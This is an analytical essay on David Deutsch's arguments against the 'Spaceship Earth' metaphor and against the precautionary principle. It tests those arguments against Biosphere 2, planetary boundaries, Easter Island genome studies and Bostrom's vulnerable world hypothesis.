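# David Deutsch's case against "Spaceship Earth" and against precaution

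## The "Spaceship Earth" idea and Deutsch's argument against it

David Deutsch is a physicist at the University of Oxford who founded the quantum theory of computation, the study of what computers could do by exploiting quantum physics. His second book for general readers, *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), ranges well beyond physics. In it, he argues that all progress has come from the search for good explanations, and that this search need never end. In a review, Berry (2011) attributed the book's optimism to confidence in human inventiveness rather than any assurance that things will turn out well.

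One idea the book argues against is "Spaceship Earth", the picture of Earth as a closed, finite vessel that keeps its passengers alive and that they must carefully conserve. Deutsch replies that people's own knowledge, rather than Earth, keeps them alive. He concludes from this that survival depends on creating new knowledge, and that a policy of avoiding whatever is not known to be safe is itself dangerous. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether the reply is right.

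### Where the metaphor came from

The ship originally represented plenty. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American economist Henry George described the world as "a well-provisioned ship" whose crew can open a hatch and find more food when supplies above decks run short. George objected to a few people controlling access to these supplies.

The metaphor came to include scarcity in the 1960s. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said in a 1965 speech there that humanity travels on a little ship "dependent on its vulnerable reserves of air and soil". In a talk called *Earth as a Space Ship* (1965), the economist Kenneth Boulding said the planet had become "closed, limited, crowded". Boulding (1966) then applied the metaphor to economics in *Economics of the Coming Spaceship Earth*. He contrasted a "cowboy economy", in which success means digging up and throwing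 away as much as possible, with a "spaceman economy" on a ship "without unlimited reservoirs of anything". The spacemen would measure success by the condition of everything they have, including their own bodies and minds, and would try to maintain it with as little production and consumption as possible.

That sounds like the view Deutsch attacks, but Boulding also sorted the inputs of an economy into matter, energy and information, and called information "by far the most important". He described capital as "frozen knowledge". His evidence was that Japan and Germany rebuilt most of the capital they lost to bombing within about ten years of the war because their people still knew how, while Indonesia, which lacked the knowledge, did not acquire the capital. He thought people could in principle recycle matter indefinitely if they had enough energy. He considered energy the harder constraint,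 but expected fusion, if it became economic, to extend the supply by tens to hundreds of thousands of years.

In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969), the designer Buckminster Fuller defined wealth as energy plus know-how. He argued that wealth can only increase, because energy is conserved and know-how "can only increase", since every experiment teaches something. This is poor thermodynamics, because the total amount of energy is conserved but the usable part runs down, as Boulding saw. Fuller thought it significant that the ship came without an instruction book, because people had to learn by experiment which red berries would feed them and which would kill them. The planet's stock of easy resources was a cushion that let them survive their ignorance while they learned, much as the food in an egg sustains a chick until it can walk. He believed that the cushion was now used up,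 and he called living off fossil fuels "lethally ignorant".

Deutsch agrees with Fuller and Boulding about the importance of knowledge, and both made the point before he did. He disagrees with Fuller's view that the ship is "superbly designed", because he thinks any competent designer would have made it kinder to its inhabitants. He disagrees with Boulding about whether the reservoirs set a limit. In a TED talk, Deutsch (2005) argued against a version of the metaphor in which Earth is uniquely suited to sustaining people, the universe outside is implacably hostile and humanity gets a single chance. That version is closer to Stevenson's speech than to the *Operating Manual*. It fairly describes what many people believe, but it leaves out much of what Fuller and Boulding, the metaphor's two main theorists, wrote.

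### The argument in steps

Deutsch uses the word "knowledge" more broadly than most people do. In the podcast *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), he described it as a kind of information that is true and useful and that tends to keep itself in existence. For example, a scientist throws away most scribbled ideas but keeps the good one, which other scientists then study and copy. Knowledge in this sense can exist without a knower, in a book or in the base pairs of a gene. According to *The Beginning of Infinity*, which Eliason's notes quote at length, only two known processes create it: biological evolution and the thinking of people.

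With that definition in hand, the case against Spaceship Earth runs as follows.

1. People without technology die almost everywhere on Earth, including the region where they evolved.
2. Clothing, fire, farming and medicine keep them alive, and all of these are products of knowledge.
3. Whatever the laws of physics permit, people can achieve, given the right knowledge.
4. Almost every place in the universe holds enough matter, energy and evidence to make a start.

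Therefore what limits people, on Earth or anywhere else, is knowledge and not resources.

Deutsch's conclusion depends on the step about matter, energy and evidence, but he does not number his steps, and a reader can easily miss this one.

The claim about unaided nature is mostly right. Deutsch told Harris that life in the Great Rift Valley of East Africa was "sheer hell" for the humans who evolved there, and that some of their predecessor species had already made it more bearable by inventing clothes, fire and weapons. Deep Dish's *Book Review*, paraphrasing the book, lists unsafe water, parasites, predators and disease as hazards. Deutsch also says that without technology he would die within hours in December in Oxford, his own city. The novelist Charles Stross had made a similar argument before the book came out. Physics Today's *How habitable is the earth?* (2009) quotes him calling the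 planet uninhabitable, "to a first approximation", from the point of view of prospective interstellar colonists.

Deutsch writes that intergalactic space would kill him in seconds and primeval Oxfordshire in hours, and he treats the difference as trivial, "life support" only in a contrived sense. But the difference exists because Oxfordshire has air at the right pressure, tolerable gravity and a shield against radiation. A naked man in an Oxford winter dies of cold, not suffocation, and a coat would save him, which it would not do in space. The example proves that the biosphere is not enough to keep people alive, but it doesn't show whether they could live without it.

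The claim about clothing, fire and farming has the same gap. Even if nobody can survive without knowledge, it may also be true that nobody can survive without air, soil and a climate that people did not make. The Independent's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* reports Deutsch's point as being that the natural ecosystem can hardly support human beings, "certainly in any numbers". But eight billion people need far more topsoil and fresh water than a few foraging bands did, as well as far more knowledge. Do the Math's *Unsustainable Goose Chases*, which takes the opposite extreme to Deutsch, argues that farming uses up a stock it inherited, because ploughing exposes soil to wind and water, irrigation slowly salts it, and harvests remove minerals that farmers do not fully put back. The essay goes on to reject agriculture altogether, which its evidence does not come close to supporting, since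 fields lost to salt in one place do not show that no method of farming can last. Its narrower point still holds, that farmers apply their knowledge to soil and water that can be depleted.

Deutsch could give a good answer, based partly on Boulding's point that matter becomes a resource only once somebody knows what to do with it. But Deutsch's own definition of knowledge complicates this answer. If genes contain knowledge, then photosynthesis and nitrogen fixing by soil bacteria are also applications of knowledge, which evolution created. Knowledge does keep people alive in this sense, but a large part of it is not theirs. In the book Deutsch draws the stronger conclusion that people "support themselves by creating knowledge", which is not yet true of the oxygen they breathe.

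Deutsch's next and boldest step is a claim he calls the momentous dichotomy. Either a law of nature forbids a given physical transformation, within a given time and with given resources, or people could achieve it with the right knowledge. He argues that there is no third possibility. If no law forbade a transformation, yet it remained out of reach however much anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature. Laws of nature describe such regularities, so a law would forbid the transformation after all.

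Harris suspected a verbal trick, like the proofs that define God into existence, and offered a counterexample. Two surgeons are on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know everything about removing an appendix, but they have no instruments, and everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. Deutsch conceded that if the island has no metal, it could easily be that no knowledge present there would save the patient. He counted this as a restriction that the laws of physics impose on people in particular times and places.

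This keeps the dichotomy true, but only by counting a shortage of metal as a physical limit, like the speed of light. The dichotomy then no longer supports the conclusion that knowledge is the limit and resources are not, because on the island the limit is metal. "Possible in principle" does not mean "affordable" or "in time", and Deutsch does not claim otherwise. He says in the TED talk that humanity will survive only if it creates the relevant knowledge in time. His argument therefore depends on how often people are in the situation of Harris's island, a question he answers with the cube.

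### A cube of empty space

In the talk, Deutsch describes a typical place in the universe as far from any galaxy, less than three degrees above absolute zero, and more than a million times emptier than the best vacuum engineers can make on Earth. It is so dark that if the nearest star exploded, no one there would see a glimmer. He asks the audience to imagine a cube of this space the size of the solar system, which would contain about a million tons of matter, almost all of it hydrogen. A machine could collect the hydrogen and fuse it into heavier elements, producing power as well. Chemistry could turn those elements into materials for a space station with scientists on board. They would have evidence to study, since even a present-day telescope would show galaxies in every direction. Deutsch argues that if people could create knowledge without limit there, they could do so almost anywhere,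 including on "a polluted or messed-up Earth." He concludes that "the limiting factor, there and here, is not resources but knowledge."

Deutsch's numbers are sound. A cube wide enough to contain Neptune's orbit is about nine billion kilometres along each edge, so a million tons of hydrogen spread through it would be about one atom per 1,200 cubic metres. The average density of ordinary matter in the universe is a few hundred times higher, so his estimate is cautious. Fusing that much hydrogen into helium would release roughly 6 × 10²³ joules, about a thousand years of humanity's present energy use.

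A collecting field a million kilometres wide and a million high, moving at one per cent of the speed of light, would need more than seven million years to sweep the whole cube once. Deutsch is relaxed about such delays (he jokes that biology field trips from the station would take several hundred million years), but people with an urgent problem could not wait that long. A million tons is ample for a colony of scientists, which is all Deutsch claims the cube could house, but divided among eight billion people it comes to 125 grams each. The example therefore does not support the idea that resources could not limit a population of the present size.

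Deutsch told Harris that the cube must be "primed" with knowledge already built into a physical object, a generalised 3-D printer that can make anything or make the machine that makes it. Somebody has to build that printer elsewhere and send it, and Earth is the only place known so far to have produced anyone who could try. The thought experiment establishes that a colony, once started, need not depend on a planet like Earth, which weakens the "nowhere else to go" part of the metaphor. It does not show that people can treat Earth as dispensable while they still live on it.

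### Biosphere 2

In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into a glass and steel enclosure in the Arizona desert for two years. Its builders called it Biosphere 2, because Earth was the first, and gave it a rainforest, a savanna, a small ocean, marshes and a farm on a little over three acres. The project was rich in resources by any ordinary standard. The builders spent about $200 million on it. According to figures in *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*, electric generators supplied an average of 700 kilowatts, or nearly 90 kilowatts per resident.

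Biosphere 2 could not keep its air breathable. *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar* recounts that oxygen fell from 20.9% to 14.2% in sixteen months, and the managers had to add more from outside. Microbes in the rich imported soil were consuming oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the structure's bare concrete absorbed it first, forming calcium carbonate. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* also lists a slow leak as a cause, and concludes that designers of sealed habitats must account for all the oxygen, carbon dioxide and water together.

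Environmental writers thought the episode vindicated the spaceship idea. *A Road Map for Natural Capitalism*, by Lovins, Lovins and Hawken, contrasted the $200 million project, which failed to provide for eight people, with the planet, which "effortlessly" provided for six billion. Donella Meadows, a systems scientist, had made a similar point before the residents went in, using the project's budget, then $30 million for 2.25 acres, as a first rough price for the services that nature supplies free. The project eventually cost several times as much per acre and still failed to provide those services.

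Deutsch would most likely answer that Biosphere 2 lacked only knowledge, and the facts would give him a strong case. The residents had land, energy and money, but no explanation of what soil and concrete would do together. Later projects also suggest that people can learn. *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* reports that two crews of four took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed habitat in Beijing, for 370 days in 2017 and 2018. Plants and other organisms regenerated their oxygen, water and food. The habitat had about a four-hundredth of Biosphere 2's volume. In another sealed experiment, which lasted 180 days, automatic control kept oxygen mostly within a moderate range, though *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* still calls stability in a closed loop "a real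 challenge". According to the World Economic Forum (2025), scientists now use Biosphere 2 to study how such systems work.

A year is a short trial. Do the Math's *Biosphere Theatrics* argues that Biosphere 2 had only enough "inertia" to stay habitable for a while, and that a fair test of a replacement for Earth would last thousands of years. That standard is severe, but Deutsch's argument does leave out the importance of inertia. Small artificial systems need precise control because they lack the biosphere's enormous buffers. In a sealed building, one unforeseen reaction between soil and concrete can use up a third of the oxygen in sixteen months, while in the open atmosphere nobody would notice it. A large reserve lets people survive things they do not understand, which is what Fuller meant by a cushion for ignorance. If, as Deutsch insists, knowledge will always be incomplete and unforeseen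 problems will always arrive, such reserves will remain useful however much people learn.

### The planet's own reserves

Earth scientists have tried to measure how far people are drawing those reserves down. The planetary boundaries framework covers nine processes that keep the planet roughly as it has been since farming began, including climate, fresh water, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles and ocean acidity. It sets a limit for each, beyond which the risk of serious change rises. The *Planetary Health Check 2025*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that seven of the nine limits had been crossed, most recently the one for ocean acidification. Airborne particles and the ozone layer were still within their limits.

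This is decent evidence against anyone who thinks Earth needs no looking after, but it is weaker evidence against Deutsch. Crossing a boundary raises the risk, and how much harm follows depends on what people then do, which is his point about a messed-up Earth. Chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, and farmers now feed a large share of humanity with it, but the run-off is one reason we have crossed the nitrogen boundary. Knowledge removed one shortage and created the next problem, much as Deutsch says it always will. Knowledge also protected the ozone layer, because chemists worked out what was destroying it and governments then banned the chemicals. In that case, though, it helped by showing people which of Earth's natural systems to leave alone.

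Barnum's 2012 review of *The Beginning of Infinity* summarises Deutsch's position as the view that problems are solvable, and that when people fail to solve one, it is because they didn't acquire the knowledge they needed. On that reading, no failure could count against the thesis, and the death of a crew in a sealed dome would confirm it as well as their survival would. This would not trouble Deutsch, a follower of the philosopher Karl Popper. He told Harris that testability separates science from other subjects, and that a philosophical claim can be untestable and still be open to criticism. That defence is fair enough for the dichotomy.

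Deutsch's conclusion that "the limiting factor is not resources but knowledge" is a claim about actual situations and can be checked against them. Some cases favour it, such as Biosphere 2 and Boulding's comparison of Germany with Indonesia, where resources were available or easily rebuilt and know-how made the difference. Harris's island counts against it. Deutsch could reply that the surgeons there would have managed if they had known of a substitute for metal, or had known to pack a scalpel. But by the same reasoning, any gap in knowledge could be blamed on a lack of laboratories, trained people or time. Since knowledge can often replace resources and resources can often be used to gain knowledge, the dichotomy alone cannot show which is scarcer in a given case.

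## From survival by knowledge to the case against precaution

Deutsch's case against precaution rests on what he calls the principle of optimism: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." The principle applies the momentous dichotomy to anything people want to be rid of. When they try to remove an evil and fail, it is because they did not know enough in time. In *The Bright Side*, a magazine extract from the book, Deutsch counts disease and ageing among these evils. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics prevents anyone from turning it into the same person in good health.

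The principle follows from the dichotomy only if the prohibitions in the laws of physics are not themselves evils, which Deutsch explicitly assumes. For example, he does not think that our inability to prophesy stops progress. He also accepts that people may lack the time or wealth to remove a particular evil now, much as he conceded to Harris about the surgeons on the island.

Deutsch calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success", and he distinguishes it from both blind optimism and blind pessimism. Bizcommunity quotes his definitions of blind optimism, which is going ahead as if one knew that nothing bad would happen, and blind pessimism, which is "avoiding everything not known to be safe". Deutsch identifies blind pessimism with the precautionary principle.

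Deutsch illustrates the better attitude with an old story. A man sentenced to death by a king wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk within a year. When a fellow prisoner asks why he made such a promise, he replies, "The king might die. I might die. Or the horse might talk!" Deutsch adds that the man might also escape, persuade the king to repeal the law he broke, or learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk. Each of these may be unlikely, but the man needs only one, and he cannot plan as if he will never have a new idea.

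The story is slightly too convenient for Deutsch's argument. The king has already condemned the prisoner, who loses nothing if the bargain fails, whereas people debating precaution are usually deciding whether to take a risk they could decline. Deutsch thinks nobody can really decline risk, because doing nothing is also a gamble. In the TED talk, he points out that most of the species and civilisations that ever existed are gone, and that a supernova a few light years away would kill everyone on Earth. If knowledge keeps people alive, a rule that slows its growth puts them in danger.

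### What the precautionary principle asks for

The best-known weak version of the principle is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures". It does not require them to forbid anything or to take measures that cost more than they are worth.

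A strong version came out of a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network. According to the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the 32 participants included scientists, activists and treaty negotiators. Their statement drops both of Rio's limits, since any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to trigger it and it sets no test of cost. It also extends precaution to "all human endeavors" and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The organisers explained that the people responsible "must vouch for its harmlessness".

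Blind pessimism is closest to that last phrase. No new technology could meet such a standard if officials took it literally. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded by the podcaster Walker, Deutsch told the psychologist Steven Pinker that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the day of its first public demonstration. He presumably meant William Huskisson, who died at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, though the public had been watching locomotives for years by then. But even the Wingspread statement is milder than Deutsch's formula. It applies only once an activity "raises threats of harm", it leaves open what the precautions should be, and it calls for a review of the alternatives, "including no action".

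Deutsch comes close to accepting the Rio version. He says in the talk that when people know of a coming disaster and can avoid it for less than it would cost, "there isn't going to be much argument". Governments wrote the Rio principle, however, for dangers that scientists suspect but cannot yet prove. Deutsch discusses dangers that people know of and dangers that nobody has thought of. He passes over suspected dangers, which are the subject of most disputes about precaution.

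### Dangers that nobody foresees

His main argument in the talk is that there will always be problems "we do not yet foresee", and that precautions cannot avoid them. Nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. Deutsch told Pinker that if someone in 1900 had asked how to generate all the electricity the world would want in 2000, nobody would have looked for the answer in the uranium atom. If people cannot say what they will discover, they cannot list the dangers that their discoveries will create or reveal, so they need to be good at fixing problems after they arise. He gives the example of a doctor who sees a patient with a punched nose and does more than advise on avoiding punches.

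Refrigerators are a good example, though Deutsch does not use it in the talk. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace refrigerants that poisoned people or caught fire. They seemed harmless by every test then available, and chemists did not work out until 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The Wingspread statement lists ozone depletion among the harms that call for more precaution, yet its rule would probably have allowed CFCs.

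The example Deutsch did use is much weaker. He said that in the 1970s "the best available science" predicted that industrial emissions would soon bring on an ice age in which billions would die. For *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979 about climate over the coming decades or century. They found 7 that pointed to cooling, 44 to warming and 20 that were neutral. By the end of 1983, other papers had cited the warming group 2,043 times and the cooling group 325 times.

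Deutsch's claim had some basis. Thermometers had shown a cooling trend since the 1940s, and in 1971 two climate scientists, Rasool and Schneider, calculated that quadrupling the dust and smoke in the air might start an ice age. Critics quickly found flaws in the calculation, and by 1978 climate modellers had concluded that greenhouse warming was the stronger effect. Peterson and colleagues found the prediction of billions of deaths in a popular book, Lowell Ponte's *The Cooling* (1976). Even the scientist who wrote its preface said he could accept very few of its pages without question.

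Deutsch told the ice-age story to show that "we can't always know", but scientists appear to have foreseen global warming. Advisers to President Johnson warned in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate by 2000. A 1979 National Research Council report warned in its foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Deutsch's general point about unforeseen problems still holds, because CFCs support it well enough.

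In the talk, Deutsch concluded that it was already too late to avoid a climate disaster. He thought the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions, would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and only postpone the problem a little. He wanted more work on ways to lower the temperature, such as swarms of mirrors in space, and on ways to live with a higher one. He later went further in an interview with the science journalist Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, where he ranked geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) as the most important response, followed by protecting people from the effects and then cutting emissions.

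So Deutsch accepts prevention in principle but thinks it too expensive in this case. His test is whether avoiding a disaster costs less than suffering it, but in the talk he gives a cost for Kyoto and not for the warming. Prevention can also become cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2005, largely because manufacturers learned how to make them better, and that is new knowledge used to avoid a problem. The argument from unforeseen dangers doesn't require people to choose between prevention and repair, and Deutsch himself asked for problem-fixing and "not just problem avoidance".

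In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Read agrees with Deutsch that nobody can predict the results of creative thought without having done the thinking. But he takes this as a reason for more precaution, because a danger that nobody can calculate may be worse than one they can. If climate models are unreliable, as sceptics say, things may turn out worse than the models show as well as better. He also argues that precaution can work on dangers nobody has foreseen. He wants societies to lower the stakes in general and to organise themselves to cope when something goes wrong. Large reserves, which Biosphere 2 lacked, would be one way to do that.

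Deutsch could agree with much of this. Kagach, in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, quotes a passage in which Deutsch judges institutions by how well they correct mistakes, which includes "recovering from disasters". Deutsch and Read disagree about what to do by default. Read thinks a presumption in favour of new technology is hubris. But people who do not know what a technology will do often do not know what will happen without it either. Read partly admits this when he answers the complaint that precaution would keep everyone indoors for fear of traffic. He replies that staying in has its own risks, such as lack of exercise, and that people must judge what is precautious "on balance". Uncertainty alone does not settle that judgement. It may still favour precaution where the possible gain is small and the possible loss has no limit, which are the cases Read has most in mind.

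### Whether the strong rule defeats itself

In the book Deutsch also tries to turn the strong rule, which is to avoid everything not known to be safe, against the people who hold it. Past civilisations were poor, had feeble technology and misunderstood the world, and he compares their caution about new ideas to wearing a blindfold while sailing in dangerous waters. They failed because they knew too little. Pessimists who think the present is different cannot be sure that today's knowledge has no dangerous gaps. If they followed their own rule, they would avoid relying on that knowledge and would innovate instead, which Deutsch says would always have helped in the past.

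This argument works as a refutation but less well as advice. Neither innovating nor refraining from it is known to be safe, so the strong rule forbids both. That makes the rule useless, which is reason enough to drop it but not a reason to favour innovation. Deutsch needs his historical claim for that. The claim is plausible for human knowledge as a whole, but it is false of many single inventions (leaded petrol harmed children for decades), and no earlier society had an invention that could have killed everyone.

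The argument is more useful for exposing a bias in the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread rule, someone who proposes a new activity has to defend it, while a dangerous old practice can continue because nobody is proposing it. Deutsch gave Pinker the example of driverless cars. People seem to want them to be ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers, when even a slightly safer car would save lives. He thought the higher demand could be reasonable in some situations, for instance if the cars killed people in particularly horrible ways. The Wingspread organisers saw the opposite bias, complaining that risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left the victims to prove the harm. Both complaints can be right about different industries, and the remedy for both is to compare the new product or activity with what it would replace.

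### Static societies and Easter Island

Deutsch thinks that most societies in history have been static, meaning that their customs suppress new ideas and they change too slowly for their members to notice. Eliason quotes his remark that a pessimistic civilisation thinks it "immoral to behave in ways that have not been tried and tested". But problems keep arising, and a society that cannot produce new ideas will eventually meet one that its old ideas cannot solve. Deutsch concludes that such societies perish for lack of knowledge.

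His example is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, in the South Pacific. According to Dargo's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, which summarises the chapter, the islanders cut down their forest to move their giant statues, build canoes and houses, and burn their dead. When this caused serious trouble, they tried to make even more and bigger statues. The geographer Jared Diamond had popularised the story of the island's collapse in *Easter's End*, an article in Discover, and elsewhere. Many readers took the story as a warning against using up resources, but Deutsch reads it as a warning against running out of ideas.

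The collapse probably never happened. On the usual account, about 15,000 people lived on the island until war and famine in the 1600s left between 1,500 and 3,000. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested this account with DNA from 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. These people lived after the supposed collapse but were probably born before the well-documented disasters of the 1860s. If most of the population had died in the 1600s, the small number of survivors would have affected how genetic variants cluster together in their descendants.

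The genomes indicated that the breeding population was smallest around the time people first settled the island and grew steadily afterwards. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues simulated the genomes that different histories would have produced. Histories in which a second crash left between 10 and 50 per cent of the population did not match the real data. There is good evidence for a catastrophe that came from outside, in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders. Smallpox followed, and about 110 people were left.

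The islanders did lose their forest, although rats that came with the first settlers may have contributed, and DNA cannot measure the ecological damage. But the population kept growing while the forest disappeared, so it did not die out for lack of new ideas. Deutsch wrote thirteen years before the genome study and relied on a story that was very popular and already disputed. The study poses the same problem for those who use the island as a warning about resources.

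Part of his point may still hold. The islanders had no guns to use against the raiders and no vaccine against smallpox, although doctors elsewhere had been vaccinating since the 1790s. More knowledge would have saved many of them. But the raiders came from a society that had more knowledge, including how to cross an ocean and carry people off. The islanders' case shows how dangerous it can be to know less than one's visitors, but not that a slow-changing society destroys itself.

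Openness to new ideas does not guarantee survival either. Dargo's summary also covers Athens, one of Deutsch's favourite examples of an open society. Its golden age ended when Sparta, which was much more hostile to new ideas, defeated it. Deutsch writes that, as far as he knows, no historian has studied the history of optimism, and he guesses that every earlier burst of criticism and progress soon ended. Without these examples, he can still defend the more modest claim that a society which has stopped learning has no way to deal with a problem it has not met before.

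### Holding back one technology

That is enough to condemn precautionary stasis, a general halt to new knowledge or technology for the sake of safety, but few people want such a halt. Most advocates of precaution want to restrain a particular technology while other research continues, and a society that does this is not static.

The most developed form of the idea is differential technological development, the strategy of slowing the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up those that protect people from nature or from other technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with a much older precedent, the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who tried to talk rulers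 out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed defensive warfare and taught it to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

Deutsch's argument about unpredictability is a problem for this strategy, because somebody has to sort dangerous research from protective research in advance. He reminded Pinker that the knowledge needed to win the Second World War included pure mathematics and skill at crosswords. A committee ranking subjects by their defensive value in 1930 would not have ranked crosswords highly. The problem is greatest for basic research and shrinks as an application gets closer. A virologist who has bred a strain of flu to spread more easily between mammals has a fair idea of what she has made, even if she can't predict what else her methods will lead to.

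Deutsch has come close to conceding such a case. Walker asked Deutsch and Pinker whether they could name a technology whose development it would be reasonable to halt or slow. Pinker suggested gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Deutsch first distinguished halting research from keeping it secret, as the Americans kept their work on the atomic bomb. He then agreed that there could be cases for a halt, though he couldn't think of one, and allowed that there might sometimes be a case for a moratorium on gain-of-function work. But he added that bad actors will ignore a moratorium if they stand to gain a military advantage.

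Deutsch's concession is hedged, but it changes the kind of disagreement he has with advocates of restraint. He objects to a moratorium on dangerous virus research because it might not work, and whether it would work depends on laboratories, treaties and inspections. The American government paused its funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017. The pause put pressure on researchers who wanted federal money but did not stop anyone else, which is the weakness Deutsch had in mind. A moratorium could still be worth having if most of the danger came from accidents in law-abiding laboratories.

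Pinker pressed Deutsch on whether the world might have avoided nuclear weapons if nobody had paid for the Manhattan Project. Deutsch replied that the weapons would probably have come later, and that holding a country back in this way delays it by only a "fixed and finite amount", at a cost to that country that falls over the years. He clearly meant this as a point against restraint. Yet he also told Pinker that nuclear weapons in the hands of "the good guys" have given the world "decades of leeway" to deal with hostile states, and he counted that in the weapons' favour. By his own account, people survive if they create the relevant knowledge in time, so a finite delay is valuable whenever they can use it to find a defence.

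## Whether the needed knowledge can arrive in time

After most failures, people survive to study what went wrong, which is how shipbuilders and surgeons learned much of what they know. Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so the knowledge needed to prevent it has to exist beforehand.

Deutsch answers this well in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), an interview with the investor Naval. He said that biological evolution could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids. Evolution works by small steps that must each bring a benefit, and big impacts are millions of years apart. People can produce such a system because they can explain what an impact would do without suffering one. NASA made a start in 2022, when it changed the orbit of the small asteroid Dimorphos by crashing a spacecraft into it.

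But explanations can be wrong, and sometimes the first real test of one is the dangerous event itself. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, physicists calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later, American bomb designers expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had not realised that a form of lithium in the bomb would add to the blast (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. The designers could correct their mistake afterwards, but nobody could have done so if the physicists had wrongly ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

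### Rees's even odds

The astrophysicist Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilisation has no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Rees co-founded, describes this as the chance that human beings will survive, a much more alarming claim that Rees does not seem to believe. In Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, an interview fifteen years after the book, he called human extinction "most unlikely" but thought people would be lucky to avoid major setbacks to civilisation. The difference matters because people who survive a setback can still learn from it.

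In *The Beginning of Infinity* Deutsch rejects Rees's figure as prophecy, because the outcome depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet. He told Pinker that the real probability of human extinction through AI is likewise "unknowable". He also thinks that asking for the probability is a trap, because anyone who answers "one in a million" will be told that this is far too high for the end of the human race, and that they must therefore do whatever the questioner wants, whatever the sacrifice.

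Pinker was more charitable to such numbers, pointing out to Walker that forecasters who put figures on their beliefs and revise them as news comes in regularly beat pundits who do not. But he granted that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" people may just be picking numbers at random. Rees's even odds look like such a case, since nobody has a record of other civilisations to count. Deutsch is right not to treat the figure as a measurement, but that does not make the danger small, and he still has to judge how serious it is. He does so without a number when he tells Pinker that "we are in serious danger" from bad actors.

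According to the summary in organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Deutsch defended his principle of optimism in a debate with Rees that year, while Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. So they disagreed less about what science can do than about whether people will use it well. Deutsch can reply that bad politics is also a lack of knowledge, in this case of how to run institutions. But people must acquire that knowledge in time too, and they can be slow to do so. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, but governments did not sign the treaty restricting them until 1987.

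### Bostrom's urn and Nielsen's recipes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far mainly by luck, and that it cannot un-invent a technology.

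Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a state can readily produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had instead found that anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have used it out of hatred, madness or greed, and cities could not have survived for long.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that governments have little ability to prevent crimes, that the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and that people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would choose destruction.

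Deutsch told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He meant this as good news, but it also supports this argument. In a world of eight billion people, his estimate implies at most about 80 such people. The police can deal with that many people if they have rifles, but with easy nukes they could destroy most of the world's largest cities.

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases will produce bad policy. His point about data is a fair reply to people who say the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a single discovery could increase the danger without any trend beforehand. In 2001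 researchers in Canberra reported that, while trying to develop a contraceptive for pest mice, they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even many vaccinated animals.

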